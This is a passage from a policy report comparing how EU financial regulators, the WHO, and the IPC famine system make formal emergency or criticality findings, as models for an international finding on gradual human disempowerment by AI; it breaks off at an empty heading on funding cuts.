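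MFSA's *The European Supervisory Authorities Designate Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) explains that the authorities began with the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep, and then assessed how critical each provider was. The law sets four criteria: how a large failure at the provider would affect financial services, how important the institutions that rely on it are, whether they use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. These criteria closely match the Financial Stability Board's areas, so the European list shows that regulators can base a formal decision on such indicators.

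The European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 companies as critical ICT third-party providers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes a mix of large cloud companies, data centres, network providers and specialised financial technology suppliers. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. Google and Microsoft also supply AI models, but the list included no company whose main business is developing them.

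That may change. Officials discussing the law in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct oversight as the sector grows more dependent on them, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reports the remarks. The officials were speaking at a conference, and designating a company would still require the formal assessment.

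Regulators have good reason to look beyond the banks. Third parties caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under the law (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The report covers failures serious enough to meet the EU's reporting thresholds, and its third parties include technology suppliers of every kind.

Designation gives regulators the power to demand information, inspect a provider and recommend changes. They can fine a company that refuses to cooperate with an investigation, but cannot order it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can tell financial firms to stop using the provider. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control this gives Europe over American cloud companies, even though the list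 includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

The last resort, ordering firms to stop using a supplier, is also least usable where dependence is greatest. If 70 of 100 banks relied on one AI supplier and needed six months to replace it, an immediate order would do the damage the regulator was trying to prevent, and the supplier would know this. For the threat to be credible, the regulator has to make sure that alternatives exist before it needs them, which is a strong reason to track switching time even when nothing has gone wrong.

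### Who gains the influence

Dependence on a few AI suppliers is often better evidence that a few people hold power than that AI does. Suppose 70 banks use one company's model to assess mortgage applications. If the company's managers change how the model treats self-employed applicants, decisions at all 70 banks change, and bank staff may not find out for months. Bank staff and borrowers have lost influence to the company's managers. AI would have displaced human influence more deeply only if the managers could no longer predict or correct the model.

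The loss can still be serious for everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues worry that companies will turn the profits of automation into political influence, and a dominant supplier has more profit to spend and can make threats that governments must take seriously. A few dominant companies could therefore leave most people with little say while a small group of humans remained in charge. Whether this counts as gradual disempowerment is partly a matter of definition, but an international finding would have to be clear about who had gained the power, because the remedies differ. Breaking up a company or forcing it to share its technology could disperse its managers' power without returning any decisions from AI to people.

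A market with many suppliers could still displace humans. If 100 companies each supplied AI to one bank, the index would be very low, at 100, but AI could still decide every mortgage with nobody able to refuse. Competition among suppliers might even speed up displacement. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand over more to AI because their rivals do, and having many cheap, capable suppliers makes that easier.

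Low concentration is a poor target in itself, because concentration can also help people regain control. A government could inspect three AI companies much more thoroughly than 300, and it could require all three to include the same way of switching their systems off. When free models run on thousands of private computers, customers depend less on suppliers, but the government has fewer points at which to intervene.

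The Financial Stability Board's draft practices separate these problems better than the index does, because they distinguish moving to another supplier from doing the work manually. A bank that can move to another AI supplier is protected from the first supplier's managers. But if every alternative is another AI system, its staff are as dependent on AI as before. Only a bank that can also do the work manually can do without AI, and it can check this ability with the drills used to test expertise. An authority could separately record the number of critical services that could move to another supplier in time and the number that people could take over.

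### The four questions for supplier dependence

Europe can already measure part of this dependence regularly, because DORA requires the financial firms it covers to keep registers of their technology contracts in a common format. Those registers would be much more useful if they also recorded the underlying model, the cloud it runs on and an estimate of how long switching would take. Other regions would need similar registers, and few sectors outside finance have any. Market research provides some of the missing data, but its figures for spending, computing power and named suppliers measure different things.

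Market share is weak evidence of lost human influence. It is most useful alongside the degree of automated decision-making, which the Financial Stability Board lists separately, and a test of whether staff can do the work themselves. A dominant supplier is much more worrying if AI also makes most of the decisions and nobody could take them over.

The US merger guidelines already set a threshold of 1,800, but it is meant to identify mergers that could harm competition and has no particular connection with how long a hospital or bank can operate without its supplier. A threshold based on time would be easier to defend. If staff can cover a bank's fraud checks by hand for two days and replacing the supplier takes 30, the bank has a gap of 28 days and needs either a faster replacement or more capable staff. Each country could set its own list of essential services and still report the gap in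 days.

Supplier dependence could give an early warning because it can build up while AI still does little essential work. In 2024, British firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material, which left time to arrange alternatives. But that time can pass quickly, since the top three model suppliers' share of the named suppliers more than doubled in the two years between two surveys. Europe's first list of critical providers, published a year after the second survey, still contained no specialist AI developer.

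## How the WHO declares a global health emergency

Even with good data on AI suppliers or any of the other indicators, someone would need the authority to make a formal finding from the data. For disease, the WHO has had that authority since 2007, when the current International Health Regulations came into force. The regulations are legally binding and have 197 parties, nearly every state in the world. The WHO has declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) at least nine times.

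The WHO used a version of this power before it formally had it. When SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread between countries in 2003, the regulations then in force covered only a few diseases, such as cholera and yellow fever. The WHO recommended travel restrictions anyway, without an explicit mandate. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) explain in *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers* that this seemed to work so well that governments wrote the power into the regulations in 2005.

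### The definition

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, set out the current wording in *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024).

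The word "extraordinary" excludes the ordinary burden of disease, however heavy. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year but has never been a PHEIC. Polio remained one in 2021, when countries recorded only six cases of the wild virus. The word "extraordinary" is also an obstacle to the campaign to have climate change declared a PHEIC. The condition about other states excludes local outbreaks, such as food poisoning from one hospital's kitchen. The last condition is easier to meet, because the event only has to "potentially" require a coordinated response. "Disease" covers any illness regardless of its cause, so a toxic leak that drifted across a border could qualify.

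No number of cases, deaths or affected countries automatically makes an event a PHEIC, and the regulations do not define "extraordinary". In 2024 the Assembly asked the Director-General, who heads the WHO, to develop a risk assessment approach for these decisions, but it did not set a numerical threshold.

### When a country must notify the WHO

The process usually starts with the government of the affected country. It should be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, and then has 24 hours to notify the WHO of any event that may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza always requires notification. For other events, officials answer four questions in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations and must notify the WHO if at least two answers are yes.

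| Question | Examples of grounds for a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | More cases or deaths than usual for the place and time; infected health workers; a need for outside help |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An unknown cause; the return of a disease that the country had eliminated |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Linked cases abroad; a patient who recently travelled |
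| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Restrictions after similar events; suspect food that the country has exported; questions from foreign officials or media |

Suppose five people in one town have severe pneumonia from an unknown cause, and two of them are nurses. Infections among health workers suggest a serious impact, and the unknown cause makes the event unusual, so the government must notify the WHO even though nobody has died. Diabetes kills many people in the same country every year, but officials would answer yes only to the question about serious impact, because diabetes is not unusual, does not spread across borders and does not lead to travel restrictions.

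A large but familiar harm can therefore fail this test. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use it for gradual disempowerment, because a loss of influence that has lasted years may no longer seem unusual. Even so, some researchers have borrowed from Annex 2 in proposing rules on AI harms.

The threshold for notification is low. For example, a few questions from foreign journalists are enough to answer yes to the fourth question. This is reasonable because notifying the WHO has much milder consequences than a public declaration. The WHO generally does not share the information with other countries until it has declared a PHEIC, confirmed international spread or found another specified reason to do so.

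The WHO can also act on an outbreak that a government has not reported. It can take reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses an offer to work together and the risk is large enough, the WHO can tell other countries what it knows.

### Who makes the decision

The Director-General decides whether an event is a PHEIC, after consulting the affected country. If the two agree that it is, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC. The Director-General must consider the committee's advice along with the country's information, the Annex 2 questions, the scientific evidence and the risks to health, travel and trade.

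The Director-General also chooses the committee's members from a roster of experts. At least one should be a nominee of the affected country, which can present its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting or veto the decision. Directors-General have almost always followed the committee's advice. The exception was in July 2022, when Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a PHEIC over mpox, a viral disease that causes a rash, even though the committee could not reach a consensus.

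### Ten confirmed cases of Ebola

On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared a PHEIC over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and neighbouring Uganda. Laboratories had confirmed only ten cases, eight in the Congolese province of Ituri and two in Kampala, Uganda's capital. Ituri also had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths.

The WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives reasons under each part of the definition. The event was extraordinary partly because eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive and clusters of people were dying in several areas, which suggested the outbreak was much larger than anyone had detected. Fighting in the region made the outbreak harder to contain, and this species of Ebola virus had no approved vaccine or treatment. The disease had already spread to Uganda, which showed the risk to other states. Countries also needed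 to coordinate their response, including efforts to find out how far the virus had spread.

A numerical threshold would have worked badly here. Three days after the declaration, laboratories had confirmed 51 cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and almost 600 more were suspected. A rule requiring 100 confirmed cases would have delayed the declaration for lack of test results. The WHO instead treated uncertainty about the outbreak's size as a reason to act.

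This was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening a committee, according to WHO (2026). Tedros had consulted the health ministers of both countries and considered the matter urgent. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the decision.

The committee next met on 18 August and advised that the epidemic was still a PHEIC, and Tedros agreed, according to the WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, but the committee described the epidemic's growth in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as "of grave concern". By 17 November, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases, but none since early November. The committee met again on 17 November, and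 the next day Tedros determined that the PHEIC continued.

Tedros issued updated recommendations on 25 November. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports that he called for more intensive work where transmission was increasing and for targeted measures to identify travellers who might have been exposed. The committee also wanted faster trials of vaccines and treatments. By 24 November the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths.

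The early declaration did not prevent a very large epidemic. It may still have helped, since nobody knows how many people would have died without it, and Uganda brought its own outbreak under control. But a declaration cannot stop the fighting, and the WHO considers insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.

### What a declaration does

After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless extended. The WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) contains the first set for the Ebola epidemic. The WHO advised the two affected countries to isolate patients, monitor their contacts for 21 days and screen departing travellers. It advised neighbouring countries to prepare laboratories and rapid response teams. It did not recommend that other countries suspend flights or refuse entry to travellers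 from the affected countries.

None of this advice is binding. A country that refuses entry to travellers or delays them for more than 24 hours without a WHO recommendation must report the measure within 48 hours and explain the health reasons. The WHO can ask the country to reconsider but cannot force it to. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal note that countries have a history of ignoring such advice and can be quick to close their borders.

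A declaration does not automatically bring the WHO any money either. For the Ebola epidemic, Tedros approved an additional $3.4 million from the organisation's contingency fund, bringing the total to $3.9 million. This may have helped in the first weeks, but it was very little for an epidemic that would reach 12,000 cases. Most of the money must come from governments and other donors, and a PHEIC is partly a way to get their attention.

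Other organisations can tie their plans to a declaration. The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of the start of a major health threat. According to IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026), the mission's secretariat counted the 100 days from the date the WHO declared the Ebola PHEIC. This gave researchers a common starting date, but three months after the 100 days ended on 25 August, the WHO was still calling for faster trials.

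### Polio and the emergency that became routine

The WHO declared a PHEIC over the spread of polio on 5 May 2014, and it was still in force more than eleven years later, in mid-2025. The PHEICs that had ended by then lasted from about nine months (Zika) to a little over three years (COVID-19). Under the regulations, temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the PHEIC is declared. The WHO has nonetheless kept issuing them for polio, after repeatedly finding that the emergency continues.

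There is a reasonable case for keeping the polio emergency in place, because polio is close to eradication and ending the emergency could lead governments to relax too early. The recommendations are also useful because they ask affected countries to make sure that people are vaccinated before they travel abroad. But an emergency that lasts over a decade attracts little attention, and it is hard to keep calling the same event extraordinary. In December 2023 the polio committee acknowledged concerns about how long the emergency had lasted and said it was important to explore alternatives.

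The WHO can instead issue standing recommendations, which the regulations allow for specific continuing risks. *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Nannini and Burci, 2024) explains how these differ from temporary recommendations.

| | Temporary recommendations | Standing recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Respond to a PHEIC | Manage a specific continuing risk |
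| Is a PHEIC necessary first? | Yes | No |
| Expert advice | Emergency Committee | Review Committee |
| Duration | Three months, renewable | No fixed limit |
| Does the Assembly have to consider them? | No | Yes |
| Are they binding? | No | No |

The WHO first used standing recommendations in August 2023, for COVID-19 and mpox, after ending both emergencies. The recommendations mostly covered routine work. For COVID-19, for example, the WHO advised countries to keep monitoring the disease and reporting deaths, genetic sequences and data on how well vaccines worked.

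The standing recommendations for mpox were still in force when the WHO declared a new mpox PHEIC in August 2024. They had not prevented a second emergency, but the WHO could still declare one. For a risk that lasts for years, standing recommendations seem better than renewing an emergency declaration every few months. They would also suit gradual disempowerment better, because a reviewer could ask countries to monitor human influence without first showing that anything extraordinary had happened.

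In practice the WHO has also used temporary recommendations for long-term problems. In its April 2021 recommendations on COVID-19, it called on countries to regulate wet markets more strictly and discourage the sale of wild animals that could pass diseases to people. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal point out that this was aimed at a structural cause of outbreaks as well as the emergency itself.

### A higher level of alert

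The Assembly adopted a set of amendments to the regulations on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. The best-known change added a "pandemic emergency", a more serious kind of PHEIC. It must involve a communicable disease and meet four conditions:

1. The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or there is a high risk that it will.
2. It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or there is a high risk that it will.
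3. It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or there is a high risk that it will.
4. It requires rapid, fair and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

These conditions have no numerical thresholds either. In May and August 2026, Tedros determined that the Ebola epidemic was not a pandemic emergency. The first condition was probably the main obstacle, since nearly all the cases were in one country.

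The amendments also require the WHO to help countries get fair access to vaccines, medicines and other health products during a PHEIC. They create a committee of all the parties to help countries carry out the regulations, but the committee cannot punish countries that fail to do so. A new financial mechanism will coordinate existing sources of money, but it is not the new fund that developing countries wanted.

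Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed parliamentary approval first. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons, mostly concern about interference with their sovereignty. The US government sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). New Vision reports that earlier versions of the regulations still apply to states that reject the amendments, and that these states can withdraw their rejections at any time.

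The text of the amendments gives little support to the concern about sovereignty. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* points out that the Director-General's recommendations are still not binding. A government that disagreed with a pandemic emergency declaration could therefore ignore the advice, although it might face political pressure to follow it. The strong resistance to such a modest change suggests that a stronger power over AI would be hard to create.

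### Delay, politics and compliance

The best-known criticism of the WHO is that it can declare an emergency too late. It learned of an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare a PHEIC until August, after the disease had spread to several countries. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa before it ended in 2016. Leaked emails from the time show that senior WHO officials considered a declaration "a last resort" that "could be seen as a hostile act".

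The officials had some reason to worry. A PHEIC can lead other countries to restrict travel and trade, so an affected government may want to avoid one, and the WHO needs that government's cooperation to fight the outbreak. Critics had also accused the WHO of overreacting to the 2009 influenza pandemic, which was mild for most people. In 2026, however, the WHO declared the Ebola PHEIC a day after Uganda reported its second case, so the regulations allow a quick decision, at least when the affected governments cooperate.

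Another criticism is that a PHEIC is all or nothing. The United States and other countries proposed intermediate levels of alert during the negotiations on the amendments, but governments rejected an "early action alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC and only added a level above it. Nannini and Burci suggest that standing recommendations could make the system more gradual. This would only partly solve the problem, because standing recommendations are for continuing risks and require a Review Committee, so they are of little use as an early warning of a new outbreak.

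Critics also say that the decisions are too political and too secretive. The Emergency Committee meets in private and publishes only part of its reasoning, and the definition is vague enough that many events could meet it. The Ebola epidemic shows that some discretion is necessary. The WHO can make its use of that discretion easier to examine by publishing its reasons under each part of the definition, as it did in May 2026. But a bad decision is hard to challenge in court. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal explain that the International Court of Justice cannot hear a case against the WHO, and that legal immunity has blocked attempts to sue international organisations in national courts.

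Compliance is also weak. Nannini and Burci note that the regulations contain no mechanism for checking whether individual countries follow the recommendations. The first Ebola recommendations asked every country to report on its progress each quarter, but that request was not binding either. PHCC, a public health communication centre in New Zealand, reports that the 2024 amendments omitted proposals for stronger accountability. Binding recommendations might improve compliance among the countries that accepted them, but fewer countries would probably accept them.

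### Africa's separate declaration

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, can declare a "public health emergency of continental security". It gained this power in 2022, after the slow international response to Ebola in West Africa and the unequal distribution of vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. It first used the power for mpox on 13 August 2024, a day before the WHO declared its own emergency.

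The regional declaration may have put pressure on the WHO, but Tedros had announced a week earlier that a committee would meet. Africa CDC intended the declaration partly to let African countries raise an alarm without waiting for the WHO. By September the two organisations had agreed a joint plan with a single budget.

Africa CDC's legal criteria are even less clear than the WHO's. Its statute mentions the new kind of emergency without defining it, so the experts who advised on mpox wrote their own definition and developed criteria in nine areas, including the disease's severity and economic effects. Other experts could choose different criteria. Two bodies with separate powers might also reach opposite conclusions about the same outbreak, and governments would then have to decide which to follow. But a badly affected region can act without first persuading the rest of the world.

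## Declaring slow emergencies: famine and climate change

The WHO has no set number of cases that makes an outbreak an emergency, but hunger specialists have agreed numerical thresholds for famine, which usually develops over months. Climate change is much slower, and campaigners want the WHO to declare it a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under rules written for epidemics. A declaration on gradual disempowerment could likewise rely on agreed thresholds or be made under existing rules written for another kind of emergency.

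### Five phases of hunger

Governments, UN agencies and charities use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) to agree on how severe a food crisis is. Specialists developed it in Somalia in 2004, and more than 30 countries now use it, according to an IPC fact sheet (2024). Analysts place households in one of five phases. USAID (2023), the US government's aid agency, gives the range of acute malnutrition that analysts expect in an area at each phase.

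| Phase | Typical household | Acute malnutrition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Can meet its food and other essential needs | Below 5% |
| 2. Stressed | Has just enough food but cannot afford some other essentials | 5–10% |
| 3. Crisis | Goes short of food, or sells things it needs to earn a living | 10–15% |
| 4. Emergency | Goes very short of food, or avoids this only by desperate measures | 15–30% |
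| 5. Catastrophe or famine | Has almost no food and no way left to cope | 30% or more |

An area's phase is the most severe one that at least 20% of its households have reached or passed. Suppose 10% of a district's households are in Phase 5, 15% in Phase 4 and 30% in Phase 3. Only 10% have reached Phase 5, but 25% are in Phase 4 or worse, so the district is in Phase 4.

For a famine, the area has to cross three thresholds:

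1. At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
2. At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, meaning too thin for their height.
3. At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease. For young children the figure is four in every 10,000.

At two deaths per 10,000 people a day, a town would lose about 7% of its population in a year.

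Analysts can rarely measure all of this in a war. The IPC therefore classifies famine by the strength of the evidence. It uses "solid evidence" when the data clearly show that an area has crossed all three thresholds, and "reasonable evidence" when the data are clear for two and analysts judge that the area has probably crossed the third.

A working group in the affected country normally does the analysis. If it finds a famine or cannot agree whether there is one, the Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent experts, checks whether the classification is plausible. The IPC's central support unit or one of its partner organisations can also request a review. This outside check helps because a government may not want to admit to a famine. In July 2024 the committee concluded that there was famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan's North Darfur. Sudan's government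 rejected the finding, and by the end of the year it had suspended its participation in the IPC.

The IPC insists that it does not "declare" famines. It provides the analysis, and governments or international agencies make the formal statement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could have a similar role.

### Gaza in August 2025

On 22 August 2025, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) concluded that a famine was under way in Gaza Governorate, the part of the Gaza Strip that includes Gaza City. It had reviewed data for 1 July to 15 August and reached different conclusions for different areas.

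| Area | Households in Phase 5 | Acutely malnourished children, by arm measurement | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Gaza | 40% | Too little evidence | Not classified |
| Gaza Governorate | 30% | Above 15% | Famine, with reasonable evidence |
| Deir al-Balah | 25% | 9% | Phase 4, famine projected |
| Khan Younis | 20% | Below 15% | Phase 4, famine projected |

Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis had reached the 20% threshold for extreme food shortage. They were not yet in famine because malnutrition and deaths had not reached their thresholds.

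The malnutrition figures came from clinics and feeding programmes because fighting and restricted access had made a population survey impossible. Staff measured children's upper-arm circumference, which is quicker than comparing weight with height but identifies fewer children as malnourished. In earlier surveys in the Middle East, weight-for-height rates were typically 1.9 times as high. The IPC has a separate threshold of 15% for arm measurements, which would correspond to about 28.5% by weight for height. Many of the children were already receiving food supplements, so the committee thought the true rate was probably higher.

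The committee had much less evidence on deaths. No survey covered the six weeks in which malnutrition had risen fastest. By 15 August, Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition or starvation and was adding about six a day for the whole Strip. In an area with a million people, the famine threshold would be 200 a day. The committee still inferred that Gaza Governorate had passed the threshold, because many people were dying at home, where the ministry might not count them, and others were dying of infections or wounds that a well-fed person would have survived. Surveys from earlier in the war had also shown that official figures missed many deaths.

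Israel rejected the finding and accused the IPC of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% for Gaza and ignoring the death rate. The IPC replied on 30 August. *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), by Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli defence body that handles civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, argues that the reply created new problems instead of resolving the old ones. *Israel Rebukes Gaza Famine Designation by Multi-Agency Global Body*, from the Washington think tank FDD, points out that the evidence was "reasonable" but not "solid".

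The objection to the 15% threshold is weak, because the IPC already used that threshold for arm measurements, and the committee had used that method for Gaza since the war began. However, a rate above 15% can also occur in Phase 4, so the committee had to use other evidence to decide between the phases. The objection about deaths is stronger, because the committee estimated that the death rate had crossed the threshold but did not measure it. The committee's defence is that the rules allow such an estimate, and that a collapsed health system will record few deaths however many people die.

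The committee thought conditions in North Gaza were as bad as in Gaza Governorate or worse, but did not classify the area because it knew too little about the people still living there. A warring party can therefore avoid a finding of famine by keeping researchers out. A review of AI would have the same weakness if armies and AI companies could decide what its reviewers saw.

On the day of the finding, UN agencies called for food and medicine, but the IPC's rules do not oblige anyone to act. A ceasefire began on 10 October 2025 and more aid entered Gaza. In December, a new IPC analysis found that no part of Gaza was still in famine, although most of its people were still severely short of food. It is hard to say how much the August finding contributed to the ceasefire.

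### Why the death rate is a late signal

People usually go hungry for weeks or months before many of them die. They sell their animals or tools, eat less, lose weight and become more vulnerable to disease. A rule that requires a high death rate can therefore confirm a famine only after many people have died, as the IPC acknowledges. Somalia's 2011 famine killed about 260,000 people, roughly half of them before the declaration in July.

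Measurement can add a further delay because surveys often ask families about deaths over roughly the previous three months. If the daily death rate per 10,000 people was 0.5 in the first month, 1 in the second and 3 in the third, the average is 1.5, which is below the threshold of 2 even though the current rate is above it.

The lower phases are meant to prompt action sooner. The UN's food agency, WFP, describes Phase 4 as "the final warning for action". But a Phase 4 finding attracts much less attention than the word "famine", even when more people are dying. For example, a region of two million people with a daily death rate of 1 per 10,000 loses 200 people a day, while a camp of 400,000 that has just reached the famine threshold loses 80. In Sudan in 2024, more than 11 times as many people were in Phase 4 as in Phase 5, according to figures compiled by the World Peace Foundation (2024).

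The IPC also publishes projections. It calls a famine "projected" if analysts expect it in the most likely scenario, and reports a "risk of famine" if they think it would happen in a worse scenario that has a realistic chance. In Deir al-Balah, for example, child malnutrition was doubling about every six weeks. The committee calculated that the rate would rise from 9% to 25% by the end of September if conditions stayed the same, and it projected a famine while there was still time to prevent one.

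A famine warning that prompts enough aid to prevent the famine can look like a false alarm. In March 2024 the IPC projected an imminent famine in northern Gaza. CSIS's *Tracking Gaza’s Descent into Famine* (2025) reports that more aid entered between May and August, which gave some relief. In June the IPC reported only a risk of famine, and its estimate of the share of Gaza's people in Phase 5 had fallen from 30% to 15%. The extra aid may be why the March projection did not come true, though critics could cite the projection as a mistake. In 2025 the IPC's Famine Review Committee tried to pre-empt this criticism by writing that if better access prevented the famine it projected, people should treat that as a success.

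An international review of human influence would need similar lower warning levels and projections. If it waited until people could no longer reverse a handover to AI, it would act too late, like an agency that waits for the death rate to confirm a famine.

### The call to declare climate change an emergency

On 17 May 2026, the day before the World Health Assembly opened, the Pan-European Commission on Climate and Health called on the WHO to declare climate change a PHEIC. Hans Kluge, the WHO's regional director for Europe, had convened the commission as an independent body. Its 13 members include former heads of government and ministers, and its chair is Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister of Iceland. The call was one of 17 recommendations, which also covered health systems, local action and fossil fuel subsidies.

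According to WHO's *Climate change is a health crisis* (2026), the commission accepts that climate change does not fit the International Health Regulations, which were designed around time-bound epidemics. It considers this part of the problem and says the lack of a formal emergency has let governments treat climate change as a chronic background condition rather than an escalating threat.

Robb Butler, the WHO's special representative for climate and health in Europe, said in *Here we have a catastrophic event* (WHO, 2026) that climate change was not an epidemic and not time-bound, "so it doesn't fit into the IHR architecture". He said the commission was "looking for an alarm bell to press" and asked what could provide one for climate change if the existing rules could not.

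Saia Ma'u Piukala, the WHO's regional director for the Western Pacific, soon backed the proposal at the Assembly and said that Pacific countries were living with the effects of climate change every day, according to PINA's *WHO regional director Dr Piukala backs calls to declare climate crisis* (2026). But the decision belongs to the Director-General.

In September, researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and elsewhere made the same demand in a letter to *The Lancet*. Wits University's *Call for the WHO to declare the climate crisis a public health* (2026) reports that they want governments to form a coalition and request a declaration. They cite a forecast of 451,000 extra heat deaths between June 2026 and February 2027, during a record-breaking El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that affects weather worldwide. They also argue that climate change passes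 the regulations' four-question test, but passing only obliges a government to notify the WHO and does not make the event a PHEIC.

The WHO had not declared climate change a global health emergency by early December. In June, Karolinska Institutet's *Should climate change be declared a global health emergency?* (2026) reported that the question was under discussion at the WHO. The WHO already has a Global Action Plan on Climate Change and Health, and climate change is the first strategic objective of its work programme for 2025–2028, according to its *Health, climate change, air quality and energy* (2026). In October, the WHO used the phrase "growing health emergency" in the headline of a news release about a scientific report, but this has no legal effect.

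The campaign continued in November, when Butler co-authored Wits University's *Why the WHO must declare climate change a public health emergency* (2026), and another appeal appeared on 1 December. Tedros's successor may make the decision, because Tedros is due to step down in August 2027, according to the Global Climate and Health Alliance's *Climate & Health Inseparable in Practice So Must Be In Policy*.

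### The case against

The severity of the harm is largely undisputed. The Lancet Countdown, an annual scientific review of climate and health, attributes almost three million heat deaths from 2016 to 2023, or about 375,000 a year, to human-caused climate change. But malaria kills more people than that each year without counting as an "extraordinary event". Climate change is a long-term change in how often heatwaves happen and how hot they get, rather than an event like a single heatwave, so better death figures would not settle the legal question.

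International spread is another difficulty because heatstroke does not pass between countries, although warming helps dengue and some other infections reach new places. Supporters can reasonably compare greenhouse gases to a toxic leak that drifts across a border, but the WHO has never tested this reading of the rules. The Director-General has so far convened committees on 12 events, all outbreaks of infectious disease. Opinio Juris' *Planetary Health* (2024) criticised an earlier call, in a medical journal editorial, for broadening and blurring the criteria.

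A climate emergency would also have no obvious end. Temperatures would stay high for centuries even if the world stopped emitting carbon dioxide tomorrow. The polio emergency has lasted for years, but it has a clear end point in eradication. On climate change, the Director-General would have to keep renewing the recommendations with little prospect of stopping.

It is also unclear what those recommendations would be. Ebola has an obvious list of measures, such as isolating patients. The most important measure against climate change is to cut emissions, which governments already negotiate under a separate UN treaty. The Witwatersrand researchers reply that a PHEIC would complement those negotiations, and that the WHO could recommend better monitoring, more funding and more support for the people most at risk. These measures would be useful, but most do not require an emergency declaration.

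The WHO's recommendations in a PHEIC are only advice, and governments that have not met their climate commitments could ignore them too. Supporters sometimes overstate their legal effect. The introduction to Butler's interview mentions binding obligations on member states, and the summary of the December appeal in *While COP fails, here's how the WHO can act* (Richter, 2026) suggests that a PHEIC could offer a "binding" alternative to the UN climate talks.

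At a Karolinska Institutet seminar in May, some speakers agreed that declaring climate change a PHEIC might increase political commitment, but thought it better to keep the PHEIC for events such as Ebola outbreaks. They worried that governments might respond less urgently to the next emergency if one was permanently in force. Most of the audience nonetheless voted for the declaration.

### Two ways around the problem

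One way to avoid these objections is to declare a smaller emergency. In Think Global Health's *WHO Director General Should Convene Emergency Committee on El Niño*, Colin Carlson and Christopher Callahan propose a PHEIC for the current El Niño. El Niño has a beginning and an end, it affects many countries at once, and the WHO has already assessed its health risks as significant. Carlson and Callahan argue that the WHO could then respond to calls for action without changing what "emergency" means.

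This proposal is the most workable under the present rules, because governments could prepare for specific droughts, floods and outbreaks, and the emergency could end when the El Niño did. But it would not cover the underlying trend. The same approach to AI would allow a declaration about, for example, a major failure at an AI supplier, but not about the years of growing dependence that made the failure so damaging.

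The other way is to write new rules. The Lancet Countdown wants the WHO to create an instrument to formally recognise climate change as a global health emergency, and to use existing tools for individual crises until then. Its executive director, Marina Romanello, said the PHEIC was "very tailored to short-lived emergencies" (Anderson, 2026, *Call For New WHO Instrument To Address Climate-Driven Global Health Emergency*). Writing new rules is more honest than stretching the old definition, but it would probably take years. Eleven states rejected even the modest 2024 amendments to the regulations.

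### Are funding cuts an emergency?

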